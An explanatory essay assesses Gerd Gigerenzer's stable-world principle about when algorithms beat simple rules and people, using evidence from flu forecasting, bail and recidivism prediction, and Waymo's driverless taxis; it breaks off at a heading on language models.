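# Gerd Gigerenzer on artificial intelligence: the stable-world principle and his doubts about superintelligence

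## What is the stable-world principle, and where does it come from?

Gerd Gigerenzer is a German psychologist who studies how people make decisions with little time and incomplete information. He took his doctorate at the University of Munich (LMU) in 1977, taught at Konstanz, Salzburg and Chicago, and became a director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin in 1997, according to the profile in LMU's interview *The walls of the foyer were a riot of colors* (2025). He is now director emeritus at the institute and directs the Harding Center for Risk Literacy at the University of Potsdam. Most of his research concerns heuristics, simple rules for making decisions using a few pieces of information and ignoring the rest. He applied that research to artificial intelligence in a popular book, *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), published in German as *Klick* in 2021.

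Evan Nesterak, who interviewed Gigerenzer for Behavioral Scientist's *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, describes Gigerenzer's book as an attack on an assumption shared by technology's boosters and doomsayers, that algorithms know better than humans. Gigerenzer argues that this depends on the problem, and the stable-world principle is his account of how. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) writes, "Complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations in which large amounts of ..." Human intelligence, he adds, "has evolved to deal with uncertainty", whether the available data are big or small.

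### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

The principle comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose among actions whose results are not yet known. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty. Someone who buys a lottery ticket faces risk, because they can find out every possible outcome, what each one pays and how probable it is. A firm that launches a new product faces uncertainty. It cannot list every outcome, because customers and competitors may do things that nobody at the firm has thought of.

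The statistician Leonard Savage made the distinction more formal in 1954. The pair (*S*, *C*) is a small world if the decision-maker completely knows *S*, the set of all future states of the world, and *C*, the set of all their consequences. A small world is a situation of risk if the probabilities are also known, and of what Gigerenzer calls ambiguity if they are not. In a large world, the decision-maker knows *S* or *C* only in part, or the sets change unexpectedly. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, used a broader definition of uncertainty that would include ambiguity. They counted any situation as uncertain if the options, consequences or probabilities were not all known.

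Savage cared about the boundary because his own theory depended on it. Expected-utility theory tells a decision-maker to score each action *a* by the sum

Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

over all states *s*, where *p*(*s*) is the probability of the state and *u*(*a*, *s*) is how good the result of the action would be in that state. The best action is the one with the highest score. But nobody can write down the sum without a complete list of states, and the probabilities have to add up to 1. With states missing from the list, there is no telling how much probability to hold back for them. Savage thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory outside small worlds, even to the planning of a picnic. Economists and psychologists went on to treat it as a universal standard of rationality anyway, a history that Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, recounts as a participant in the quarrel.

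Gigerenzer applies this warning to algorithms as well as human decision-makers. An algorithm that fits a model to past data does well if the future is another draw from the same set of possibilities, and more data and computing power then bring it closer to the best available answer. If the set of possibilities can change, a closer fit to the past may not help at all. For the same reason, he distrusts the usual way of testing a model, which is to hide part of the data, fit the model to the rest and predict the hidden part. Both parts come from the same population, so the test creates a small world. He counts only out-of-population prediction as real prediction, meaning prediction for a time, place or group that differs from the one the model was trained on.

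Chess does not fit neatly into this derivation. Savage named it, alongside the picnic, as a problem beyond his theory, because no one can calculate the best sequence of moves. Gigerenzer uses chess as his standard example of a stable world, so he has not simply adopted Savage's boundary. He thinks algorithms can do well at a game whose rules and possible positions stay fixed, even if no one can work out perfect play. This seems right, at least for chess, since programs play far better than any human without having solved the game.

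### Simon's plan for thinking machines

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted to build it from human heuristics by finding out which rules of thumb experts use, writing them down precisely and giving them to a computer. When Simon and his colleague Allen Newell tested their first program, the Logic Theorist, they had Simon's wife, children and graduate students carry out the subroutines by hand. Simon and his students asked chess masters to think aloud while they played. In 1958, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years.

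IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. Simon had expected a machine to win by using human heuristics, but Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said that it played "through sheer speed of calculation". Gigerenzer argues that Simon failed to distinguish stable problems from unstable ones. In a game whose rules never change, a fast enough machine can beat humans by searching through moves, without imitating their judgment. Human heuristics are useful for ill-defined problems that change, but Simon had tried to prove their worth with chess, which is well defined and stable.

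Psychological AI, Gigerenzer's name for algorithms designed from what is known about human thinking, is Simon's plan with that restriction added. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), including Gigerenzer, present it as Simon's classic idea and give the example of the recency heuristic, which predicts that the next value will equal the latest one observed.

The diagnosis is a little too simple. Gigerenzer grants that Deep Blue relied on some human knowledge, since chess experts tuned the rules by which it evaluated positions, although AlphaGo Zero and its successors later managed without such knowledge. Simon also had a good reason to think that chess called for heuristics. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that the optimal sequence of moves is computationally intractable, and that engineers often turn to heuristics for such problems. Gigerenzer also reports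 a counterexample from Tetris, which has fixed rules and roughly 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ possible states. Researchers sped up learning algorithms for the game by exploiting the same structures that make human shortcuts work. He concedes that psychological AI may therefore have a wider domain than he assumed. Stability helps explain how brute calculation could win at chess, but human heuristics can still be useful in stable worlds.

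### Why ignoring data can help

It is not obvious why a rule that throws information away should ever predict better than one that uses it. Gigerenzer and Brighton take their explanation from statistics, where the expected squared error of a prediction splits into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If a researcher fits the same model many times, each time to a new sample of data, bias is the gap between the truth and the average of the fitted models. Variance is how widely the fitted models scatter around that average, which reflects how much the model depends on chance features of one sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict.

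Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the trade-off with the daily temperature in London in 2000. They fitted polynomials of increasing degree, which are increasingly flexible curves, to random samples of 30 observations. The more flexible the curve, the more closely it fitted the sample. But its error on new observations first fell and then rose, and a polynomial of degree 4 predicted best. They then invented a location where the true temperature curve was a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial of degree 2 predicted better there than one of degree 10, even though only the latter could match the true curve, because the simpler polynomial had some bias but far less variance.

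Gigerenzer likes to cite a rule at the far end of this scale, as he did in an interview with the analytics company Fractal. The rule divides money equally among all the investments under consideration. It estimates nothing from past data, so it has no variance, and all its error beyond noise is bias.

Another reason to ignore data is that the world changes. Suppose a weekly quantity scatters independently around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so its variance is 100. One forecaster uses the recency heuristic, and another averages the last ten weeks. Then the underlying level jumps by 50. A week later, the average contains nine old values and one new one, so it is centred on 105 when the true level is 150, a bias of 45.

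| Forecast | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value, level unchanged | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Ten-week average, level unchanged | 0 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Last value, one week after the jump | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Ten-week average, one week after the jump | 2,025 | 10 | 100 | 2,135 |

Neither method predicts the jump, and both miss by about 50 in the week it happens. The last value's error is back to normal after one week, while the average remains the worse forecast for eight weeks.

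Which rule is better overall depends on how often the level jumps, and by how much. After a jump of 50, the old values left in the average add a total of 7,125 to its squared errors before they drop out. The average's lower variance reduces its squared error by 90 every week compared with the last value. The last value is therefore better if jumps of 50 come more often than about once in 79 weeks, and the average is better if they are rarer. Jumps of 10 would add only 285, which the lower variance would offset in a little over three weeks. So knowing that a world is unstable isn't enough to choose between the rules, because the long average is still better when changes are small or rare.

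Gigerenzer's term for this dependence is ecological rationality, the fit between a decision rule and the environment in which it is used. The idea comes from Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Gigerenzer coined the term after others had used Simon's own phrase, "bounded rationality", for purposes he considered foreign to it. In one of his examples, a parent has to choose between letting a child swim in a river and letting it climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, there has been one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees, but yesterday a crocodile in the river ate a neighbour's child. The total number of accidents still favours the river, but a sensible parent concludes that the river has changed. If the neighbour had only reported that a new car had broken down, the long record would probably remain the better guide.

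The London temperatures and the jump support simple rules for different reasons. In London the underlying pattern stayed the same, and simple curves predicted better because there were only 30 observations. With enough data, their advantage would shrink. The recency heuristic has more variance than the ten-week average, but it is more accurate after a jump because it carries no bias from the past. More data from before the jump would not help the average. The calculation also doesn't show that complex algorithms in general do worse, since a ten-week average is itself simple, and a more sophisticated program might detect the jump and discard the old values.

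The argument from variance has also weakened somewhat since 2009. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), a reassessment of simplicity in science by fifteen scientists including Gigerenzer, describes a phenomenon called double descent. As a model gains parameters, its prediction error first rises, much as Gigerenzer and Brighton found, but it can fall again when the model has far more parameters than data points. In the paper's illustration, polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both achieve low prediction error on data from a curve of degree 3. Very large models can thus have both low bias and low variance, apparently because the fitting procedure steers them towards smooth solutions. The paper leaves open how well such models generalize to entirely new settings. The stable-world principle depends on the answer to that question, so the case for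 simple rules now rests more on change than on scarce data.

### Which tasks belong on which side

Gigerenzer counts chess, Go, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and routine industrial applications as stable, along with predictions in astronomy, where large amounts of data have proved useful. The notes to El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, an interview with him, also list translation. Most of the unstable problems depend on human behaviour, such as predicting who will make a good romantic partner ("love is not chess", as the publisher of his 2022 book puts it), which defendants will reoffend, how families at risk will fare, who will win an election, or when a financial crisis will strike. Epidemics are also unstable. Flu follows the seasons in most years, but a new strain can arrive in spring, as swine flu did in 2009.

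Some of these classifications are easier to defend than others. The rules of chess are written down, and anyone could have called the game stable before a computer played it well. Translation has no complete list of correct answers, and languages change. If it counts as stable mainly because machines turned out to be good at it, then the principle explains nothing about translation, and a defender could answer any counterexample by reclassifying the task. Gigerenzer's definitions do allow a task to be classified in advance, by asking whether anyone could list its possible states and whether that list is likely to change. Most practical tasks will fall somewhere in between. Flu, for example, can be stable for years and then change suddenly.

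### Three claims that often run together

Gigerenzer and his readers draw three different conclusions from the principle:

- Complex algorithms do poorly under uncertainty.
- Simple algorithms do better there than complex ones.
- People do better there than algorithms.

Complex algorithms could do poorly at a task without simpler methods doing well at it. If nobody can foresee who will commit another crime, for example, every method will have a high error rate. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer's general claim about predicting reoffending and the futures of families is only that simple algorithms typically do as well as complex ones, with less data. Equal accuracy is a good reason to prefer the simple algorithm, which is cheaper and easier to check. To show that simple algorithms can be more accurate, he needs cases such as the one in which the recency heuristic predicted flu-related doctor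 visits better than Google's search-based algorithm did.

The claim about people needs different evidence, because a computer running a heuristic gives the same answer to the same case every time, while a person relying on roughly the same heuristic may not. In one of Gigerenzer's own examples, a two-factor rule for bail decisions matched complex models and outperformed professional judges, which supports simple algorithms over human judgment.

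In interviews, Gigerenzer tends to move from criticizing complex models to recommending human judgment without noting that these are separate claims. He told Fractal that there is no evidence that complex models do better than simple rules under uncertainty, and then advised anyone facing an uncertain situation to avoid current AI applications and "solve these problems yourself". He said much the same to Behavioral Scientist about algorithms that predict reoffending, and recommended training the experts instead. But if a simple rule does as well as a complex model, the natural advice is to use the simple rule, whether or not a computer applies it. He gives that advice in *Psychological AI*, where he says researchers should first build an algorithm that people can understand, and add complexity only if it makes the predictions substantially more accurate.

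Gigerenzer thinks many simple rules come from people. He cites studies in which firefighters, military personnel and handball players tended to go with the first option that came to mind, and in which more time to deliberate tended to increase their errors. The people studied were experts, and Gigerenzer told LMU that intuition works best in an area where a person has a lot of experience. The studies compare quick human decisions with slow ones, so they are evidence that an expert should often trust a first impression over a second, but they don't show whether the expert would beat an algorithm, simple or complex, at the same task.

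## Do the forecasting studies support it?

Gigerenzer's main evidence is the failure of Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated the spread of flu in the United States from Google searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the country's public health agency, collects reports from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers and, about a week later, publishes the official figure, which is the share of visits that were for flu-like illness. Google hoped to supply the same number within about a day.

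### How Google Flu Trends failed

Google's engineers started with 50 million search queries and tested 450 million algorithms to find the one that best matched past flu data, as Gigerenzer recounts in Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt from his 2022 book. The chosen algorithm combined 45 variables drawn from the queries. The engineers trained it on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008, where its estimates had a 0.97 correlation with the official figures. A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, because correlation is unaffected by constant errors. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, note that forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

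Swine flu broke out in the spring of 2009 and peaked in October. The algorithm had learned that flu is high in winter and low in summer, so it underestimated flu-related visits for months. Google responded by raising the number of variables to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version overestimated visits in 100 of 108 weeks, in some cases by more than 50%. Google revised it again in 2013 and 2014, then shut it down in 2015.

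Gigerenzer blames the instability of both the virus and the people searching, many of whom looked up flu because it was in the news. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, mention the further concern that Google kept changing how it presented search results.

Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and colleagues tested the recency heuristic, which uses last week's official figure as the forecast for this week. The test covered every week for which Google's estimates exist, from March 2007 to August 2015. The heuristic's average error was 9% of the observed value, against 20% for Google Flu Trends. In absolute terms, the errors were 0.20 and 0.38 percentage points, while flu accounted for 1.8% of visits in an average week. The heuristic was more accurate in every year, and in most weeks in all ten regions of the country.

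This is good evidence that one number can beat a very large search for patterns, but weaker evidence that simplicity was the reason, because the two methods used different information. The heuristic had last week's official figure, while Google relied on searches. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also fitted a two-parameter regression to the same official figure, updating it every week, and found its results "basically indistinguishable" from the heuristic's. Having the official figure seems to have mattered more than having no parameters to estimate.

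### Did the official figures arrive in time?

The CDC's reporting week runs from Sunday to Saturday, and the agency publishes each week's figure on the Friday after the week ends. Someone using the heuristic can therefore predict the current week's figure on Friday, one day before the week ends. Google's archive holds its final estimate for each week, presumably from the Saturday. So the heuristic used a figure that was available in time, at least if only the final estimates count.

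However, Google updated its estimates daily, while the newest official figure was two weeks old until Friday. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2015), in *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework*, faced this gap in a CDC forecasting contest. On December 5, 2013, in week 49, they had to forecast with official data only through week 47. They produced one set of forecasts from official data alone and another that also used Google's estimates for the missing weeks.

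Revisions to the data are a bigger problem. Some providers report late, so the CDC keeps correcting its figures for weeks, and the 9% result comes from final figures that nobody had at the time. Kandula and Shaman (2019) made this criticism of earlier tests in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*. Katsikopoulos's team then repeated its own analysis with the figures as first published. The heuristic's error rose to 13%, while Google's remained 20% and the regression's was 12%. First-release figures are missing for the summers of 2007, 2008 and 2010, but exist for the summer of 2009, when swine flu was spreading. The heuristic still beats Google, but by less than the 9% against 20% that Gigerenzer gives in *Psychological AI*.

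### Combining searches with official data

Google's developers had proposed the service as a supplement to official surveillance. To test it in that role, Kandula and Shaman trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to correct each new Google estimate using recent official and Google figures. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) of three ways of estimating the current week's figure, across the whole country and its ten regions.

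| Flu season | Forecast from official data alone | Google alone | Google corrected with official data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010/11 | 0.317 | 0.546 | 0.214 |
| 2011/12 | 0.187 | 0.355 | 0.152 |
| 2012/13 | 0.431 | 5.753 | 0.617 |
| 2013/14 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.221 |
| 2014/15 | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.268 |

The corrected estimates were the most accurate in four of the five seasons, and in those four the correction reduced Google's error by 44%. In the other season, 2012/13, Google's own estimates were far off. The correction removed 89% of the error, but a forecaster who ignored Google entirely would still have been more accurate. Kandula and Shaman also found that, over all five seasons, adding the corrected estimates to official data cut the error of forecasts one to four weeks ahead by about a fifth.

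Preis and Moat got a similar result with models that they refitted every week. Adding Google's data reduced the average error by between 16% and 53%, depending on how many past weeks they used to fit the model. The 53% slightly overstates the benefit, because it comes from models fitted to only four weeks, and the version without Google's data did unusually badly in that case. The reduction was 21% with 16 weeks and 16% with 32 weeks.

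So the searches did contain information that the official figures lacked. Google's mistake was to rely on the searches alone when it could have kept checking them against the official figures. The case is therefore a poor argument for ignoring data in general, although the 2012/13 season shows that an unstable source can do harm even after correction.

### Simplicity or adaptability?

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published several commentaries on the recency study, "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence". In one of them, Castle (2021) argues that the paper confuses simplicity with adaptability. A model that always predicts the same average is very simple, but it is generally useless for a series whose level changes. Complex models can also adapt to sudden changes. Castle's example is the model that won the M4 competition, a contest to forecast 100,000 time series. It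 combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent observations more weight than old ones.

Castle also objects that the heuristic cannot forecast an epidemic while it is growing exponentially. Katsikopoulos's team answered in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022) with a family of rules that take the latest trend into account:

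prediction = last value + *a* × (last value − value before it)

With *a* = 0 this is the recency heuristic, and with *a* = 1 it assumes that the latest change will repeat in full. If cases double from 2 to 4 and then to 8, the recency heuristic predicts 4 for the last week. The full-trend version predicts 6, which halves the error but is still too low. The choice of *a* made little difference on the flu data, where the average error stayed between 8.7% and 10.4% for every value from 0 to 1. The reply also cites COVID-19 forecasts in Austria, where a rule based on the largest recent trend beat the government's expert advisers.

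Castle seems right about the mechanism, since the ten-week average in the earlier example was also simple, yet it recovered slowly. In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept that the relation between simplicity and adaptability needs systematic study. They say the question is which situations favour complex models, which is a more modest position than the excerpt's title suggests.

Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, criticize the study for covering a single time series, giving no ranges of uncertainty and never comparing the heuristic with standard epidemic models, which track how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered. The first criticism is slightly unfair given the ten regional results, but those cover one disease in one country over the same eight years. The reply agrees that ranges would be useful and leaves them to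 future research.

Moss objects, in another *Commentary on "Transparent modeling of influenza incidence"*, that a week's lead time is too short for responding to an outbreak. Health officials may also need to compare two futures, such as one in which most people wear masks and one in which they don't, but the recency heuristic gives the same forecast for both.

### Longer horizons and newer forecasts

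Gigerenzer himself reports one of the recency heuristic's limits. Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared it with a neural network, a random forest and two kinds of linear regression. Gigerenzer writes that none of them beat it when predicting one to two weeks ahead, but the neural network predicted best at three to four weeks. He also cites a test from February 2021 to May 2022, when COVID-19 was disrupting the spread of flu. Exponential smoothing came first, and no other model consistently beat the heuristic.

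These are better tests of complexity than the contest with Google, because the complex models could learn from past flu figures. The result at three to four weeks fits poorly with the stable-world principle. More can change in a month than in a week, so if only uncertainty mattered, the simple rule should have done better against the complex models at longer horizons. It did worse, probably because flu rises and falls in regular patterns that a single observation can't capture.

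The last value is now a standard benchmark. In FluSight, the CDC's flu forecasting contest, the baseline model uses the latest observed value as its central forecast and puts a range around it. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* that only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, after the pandemic had disrupted the usual pattern of flu. In 2022–23, 12 of 18 models beat it.

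In 2025, Google presented a system that uses a large language model to write forecasting programs, score them on past data and rewrite them over many rounds. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, report that 14 of its programs predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions more accurately than the CDC's ensemble, which combines forecasts from many teams. The test was retrospective, so it did not measure how the programs would perform when something unexpected happened in real time. Even so, forecasting COVID-19 is not a stable, well-defined problem, and the result counts against the claim that complex algorithms do poorly under uncertainty.

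Outside epidemics, the evidence is mixed but often favours simple rules. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 97 comparisons in which complex forecasting models increased error by 27% on average. They also describe a rule by which managers count a customer as active only if the person has bought something in the last nine months. The rule misclassified 23% of an airline's customers, against 27% for a statistical model, and 17% of a clothing firm's, against 25%. The two methods tied at an online CD retailer.

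Most of these studies show only that a simple method won in some setting. A comparison by William Sherden, which the same paper cites, comes closer to testing the principle because it covers variables that differ in stability. Economists' forecasts beat simple heuristics for government spending, which is very stable, and lost to them for interest rates, which are volatile. For economic growth, which lies in between, the two were about equally accurate. Gigerenzer would expect this pattern, although economists' forecasts involve human judgment as well as models.

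The paper also uses the example of the historian Allan Lichtman, who predicts American presidential elections by counting how many of thirteen conditions favour the party in power. He correctly predicted Donald Trump's victory in 2016, but in 2024, after the paper was published, he wrongly predicted that Kamala Harris would win.

### The bail rule

Before trial, an American judge may release a defendant or demand bail, which often means jail for people who cannot pay. Part of the decision depends on whether the defendant is likely to miss a court date. Gigerenzer describes a method by Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) for building a rule that a judge could apply without a computer:

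1. Select a small number of features. The program adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra features.
2. Regress the outcome on those features, which gives each one a precise weight.
3. Round the weights to whole numbers within a small range, such as −3 to 3.

The researchers tried the method on 165,000 adult cases involving nonviolent offences, with 64 features recorded for each defendant. The resulting rule used only age and earlier failures to appear in court.

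| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| Over 50 | 0 | | |

The rule recommends release if the total is below 3.5 and bail if it is above. A 25-year-old who has missed one court date scores 2 + 2 = 4, so the rule recommends bail. If the same person had missed no court dates, the score would be 2 and the rule would recommend release. The rule never recommends bail for people with no missed dates, who score at most 3, or for anyone over 50.

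This rule matched machine-learning models that used all 64 features, and it outperformed professional judges. The comparison with judges requires some estimation, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court. The match with the complex models is strong evidence that most of the 64 features added little, but it does not show that a person could have found the rule by intuition. A computer chose the two features and their weights from a large set of past cases. Only the idea of rounding came from psychology, from research on how people remember numbers.

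### COMPAS and the laypeople

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts have used to assess more than a million defendants. It uses over 130 variables and a secret formula. Gigerenzer says it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. His source is Dressel and Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They gave such workers short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each would reoffend within two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, individual workers averaged about 62%, and a majority vote among the workers reached 67%. A simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS.

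In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether they were right, which judges rarely learn so quickly, if at all. When Lin, Jung and colleagues removed this feedback, people did much worse than the algorithms. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more information about the defendants, and in all three of the other data sets the researchers examined.

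The original finding therefore holds for short descriptions with immediate feedback, and Gigerenzer's general statement about COMPAS goes too far. The success of the two-factor formula is a separate result, and it still supports his view that the complexity of a secret program with more than a hundred variables needs justification.

### Predicting lives and predicting choices

Gigerenzer also cites the Fragile Families study, which followed thousands of American children from birth. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues gave researchers nearly 13,000 variables about the families and asked them to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, including school grades and eviction. 160 teams submitted entries. The best predictions explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship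 and about 5% in the other four outcomes. These predictions were only slightly more accurate than those of a basic regression with four variables.

The result supports the claim that complexity adds little here, but it is doubtful evidence about unstable worlds. The organizers tested the predictions on other families from the same study, at the same age and in the same years, which is not out-of-population prediction by Gigerenzer's own standard. The world could not have changed between training and testing, so the poor accuracy must have other causes, such as chance events in a family's life or factors the surveys didn't measure.

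In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur to predict what people will choose in psychology experiments, using more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. It predicted new participants' choices better than established psychological models in almost every experiment, and it kept working when the researchers changed the story around a task. In these experiments, the experimenter decides the options in advance and usually the reward for each. Centaur therefore shows that a complex model can predict behaviour well in small worlds, which the stable-world principle allows. It doesn't show how well such a model would predict a divorce or a crime, so it doesn't refute Gigerenzer's doubts about predicting human behaviour.

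### Do people beat algorithms?

Most of the studies above compare one algorithm with another, so they don't test the claim in the subtitle of Gigerenzer's 2022 book, "Why Human Intelligence Still Beats Algorithms". In those that compared people with algorithms, the bail rule beat professional judges, and laypeople matched COMPAS only under favourable conditions.

Older research supports the same conclusion. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* describes a review of 136 studies in medicine and psychiatry that compared experts with algorithms. The algorithm was better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the expert was better in 8. Many of the winning algorithms in this literature were very simple, and some did little more than count the signs for and against a diagnosis. They were more consistent than the experts. When nine radiologists judged the same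 stomach ulcers twice, they contradicted themselves around 20% of the time.

Researchers have built simple models of how particular experts decide and tested the models against those experts. In one study, models of clinical psychologists distinguished psychotic from neurotic patients better than most of the psychologists did. This is hard to reconcile with Gigerenzer's advice to rely on people under uncertainty. Even if experts have good rules, a computer can often apply those rules more reliably than they do.

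Behavioral Scientist acknowledges that most contests between people and algorithms have taken place in fairly stable settings. A person, like the parent who hears about the crocodile, might notice that the world has changed while a program keeps applying an outdated rule. This advantage is plausible, but the flu studies cannot demonstrate it, because the method that adapted quickly to swine flu was a one-line formula without human judgment.

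## How has it fared with driverless cars and language models?

Gigerenzer's most specific forecast is about city traffic, which is full of the surprises that people are supposed to handle better than programs. Engineers grade driving automation on a scale that ends at Level 5, where a car could drive itself wherever and whenever a human could. A Level 4 car drives itself only within set areas or conditions.

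In his 2022 book, Gigerenzer predicts that there will be no Level 5 cars. Instead, he expects cities and roads to change to create "the stable and predictable environment that algorithms need" for Level 4, for example with wired highways closed to human drivers. In Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, he explained his forecast by saying that human drivers are unpredictable and AI has difficulty with uncertainty. He said that Level 4 cars already existed in restricted areas, but that people would have to become more predictable for the cars to be used more widely, and might eventually no longer be allowed to drive.

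Some readers think Gigerenzer rules out driverless cars altogether. A hostile reviewer on the blog performativebafflement quotes the forecast, including its reference to Level 5, but still accuses him of claiming that self-driving cars will never exist. The reviewer objects that passengers could already book a driverless ride when Gigerenzer was writing. Those were Level 4 cars, so they don't contradict his forecast. But his wording makes this mistake easy, because he uses "self-driving cars" to mean only Level 5 cars, and elsewhere in the book he dismisses the idea that they are "just down the road" as a commercial fairy tale.

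### Waymo's record

The best evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. It was operating in 14 American cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone that month, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

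By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human at the wheel. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. In Waymo's safety data, which run to March 2026, the figures vary widely between cities, mostly because human crash rates do.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles |
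|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 0.57 | 2.03 |
| San Francisco | 67.1 | 0.70 | 7.25 |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.91 | 2.42 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.70 | 3.35 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.93 | 6.60 |
| All five | 220.6 | 0.71 | 3.91 |

The human figures are estimates. Waymo starts from police records, adjusts them for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that allowance, Waymo's rate would still be more than 70% lower than the human rate. The human figures exclude freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The comparison is with the average driver, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober driver who is paying attention.

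The results by crash type bear more directly on Gigerenzer's argument. Over Waymo's mileage, human drivers would have had about 340 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 13. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 139 and 73. Intersections are where a driver most needs to anticipate what other people will do, and Gigerenzer expected machines to lack that ability.

Driverless cars still need human help. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California between July and September 2026 in which a remote worker helped a car, or about 4 for every 100 rides. That is about one stop every 206 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. A Level 5 car, as Gigerenzer defined it for Fractal, would have no human backup.

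### When the road changes

On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, and some blocked others. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* quotes the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests piled up. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the wider gridlock mostly to the number of lights that failed.

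Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the software in the cars did not seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service sooner. This makes the power cut a slightly awkward example for the stable-world principle. Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights and given the cars a rule for them, but it had not prepared for thousands of lights going dark on the same day. Human drivers get confused too, but they don't all wait for confirmation from the same small group of people. Injury statistics also don't count traffic jams, so the table above understates what can go wrong when conditions change.

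Smith also questions whether such cars are Level 4. Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label if a car waiting for help stops in a lane where a human driver would not. On that view, Waymo has not fully reached even the level Gigerenzer thought possible.

There have been other failures on altered roads. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 because of problems in construction zones. Cars in Phoenix had driven past signs closing the ramps and into roadworks, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The resulting recall was Waymo's sixth. Earlier ones dealt with cars that drove into floodwater and with their behaviour around stopped school buses. Gigerenzer could fairly point out that in most of these cases the road was not in its usual state.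 But Waymo updated its software and returned to the freeways at the end of July, without anyone having to rebuild them.

The first half of the forecast has held up so far, since Waymo's cars work only in set areas and with human help. The forecast has no deadline, so it could still fail and can never be finally confirmed. The second half has done badly. Waymo's cars share ordinary streets with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and cities did not have to redesign those streets or ban anyone from driving on them.

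This matters more for the principle than the success of the first half. Gigerenzer doubted Level 5 because human drivers are unpredictable, but they are just as unpredictable around a Level 4 car in San Francisco. If unpredictability were the main obstacle, the cars should have needed separate roads. A San Francisco intersection has no complete list of possible events, so by Gigerenzer's own definition it is a large world. The principle can be partly defended on the grounds that Waymo made its world more stable by choosing where to drive, since it avoided snow. Denver, where Waymo began opening to the public in September 2026, will be a better test.

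### Correlations between words

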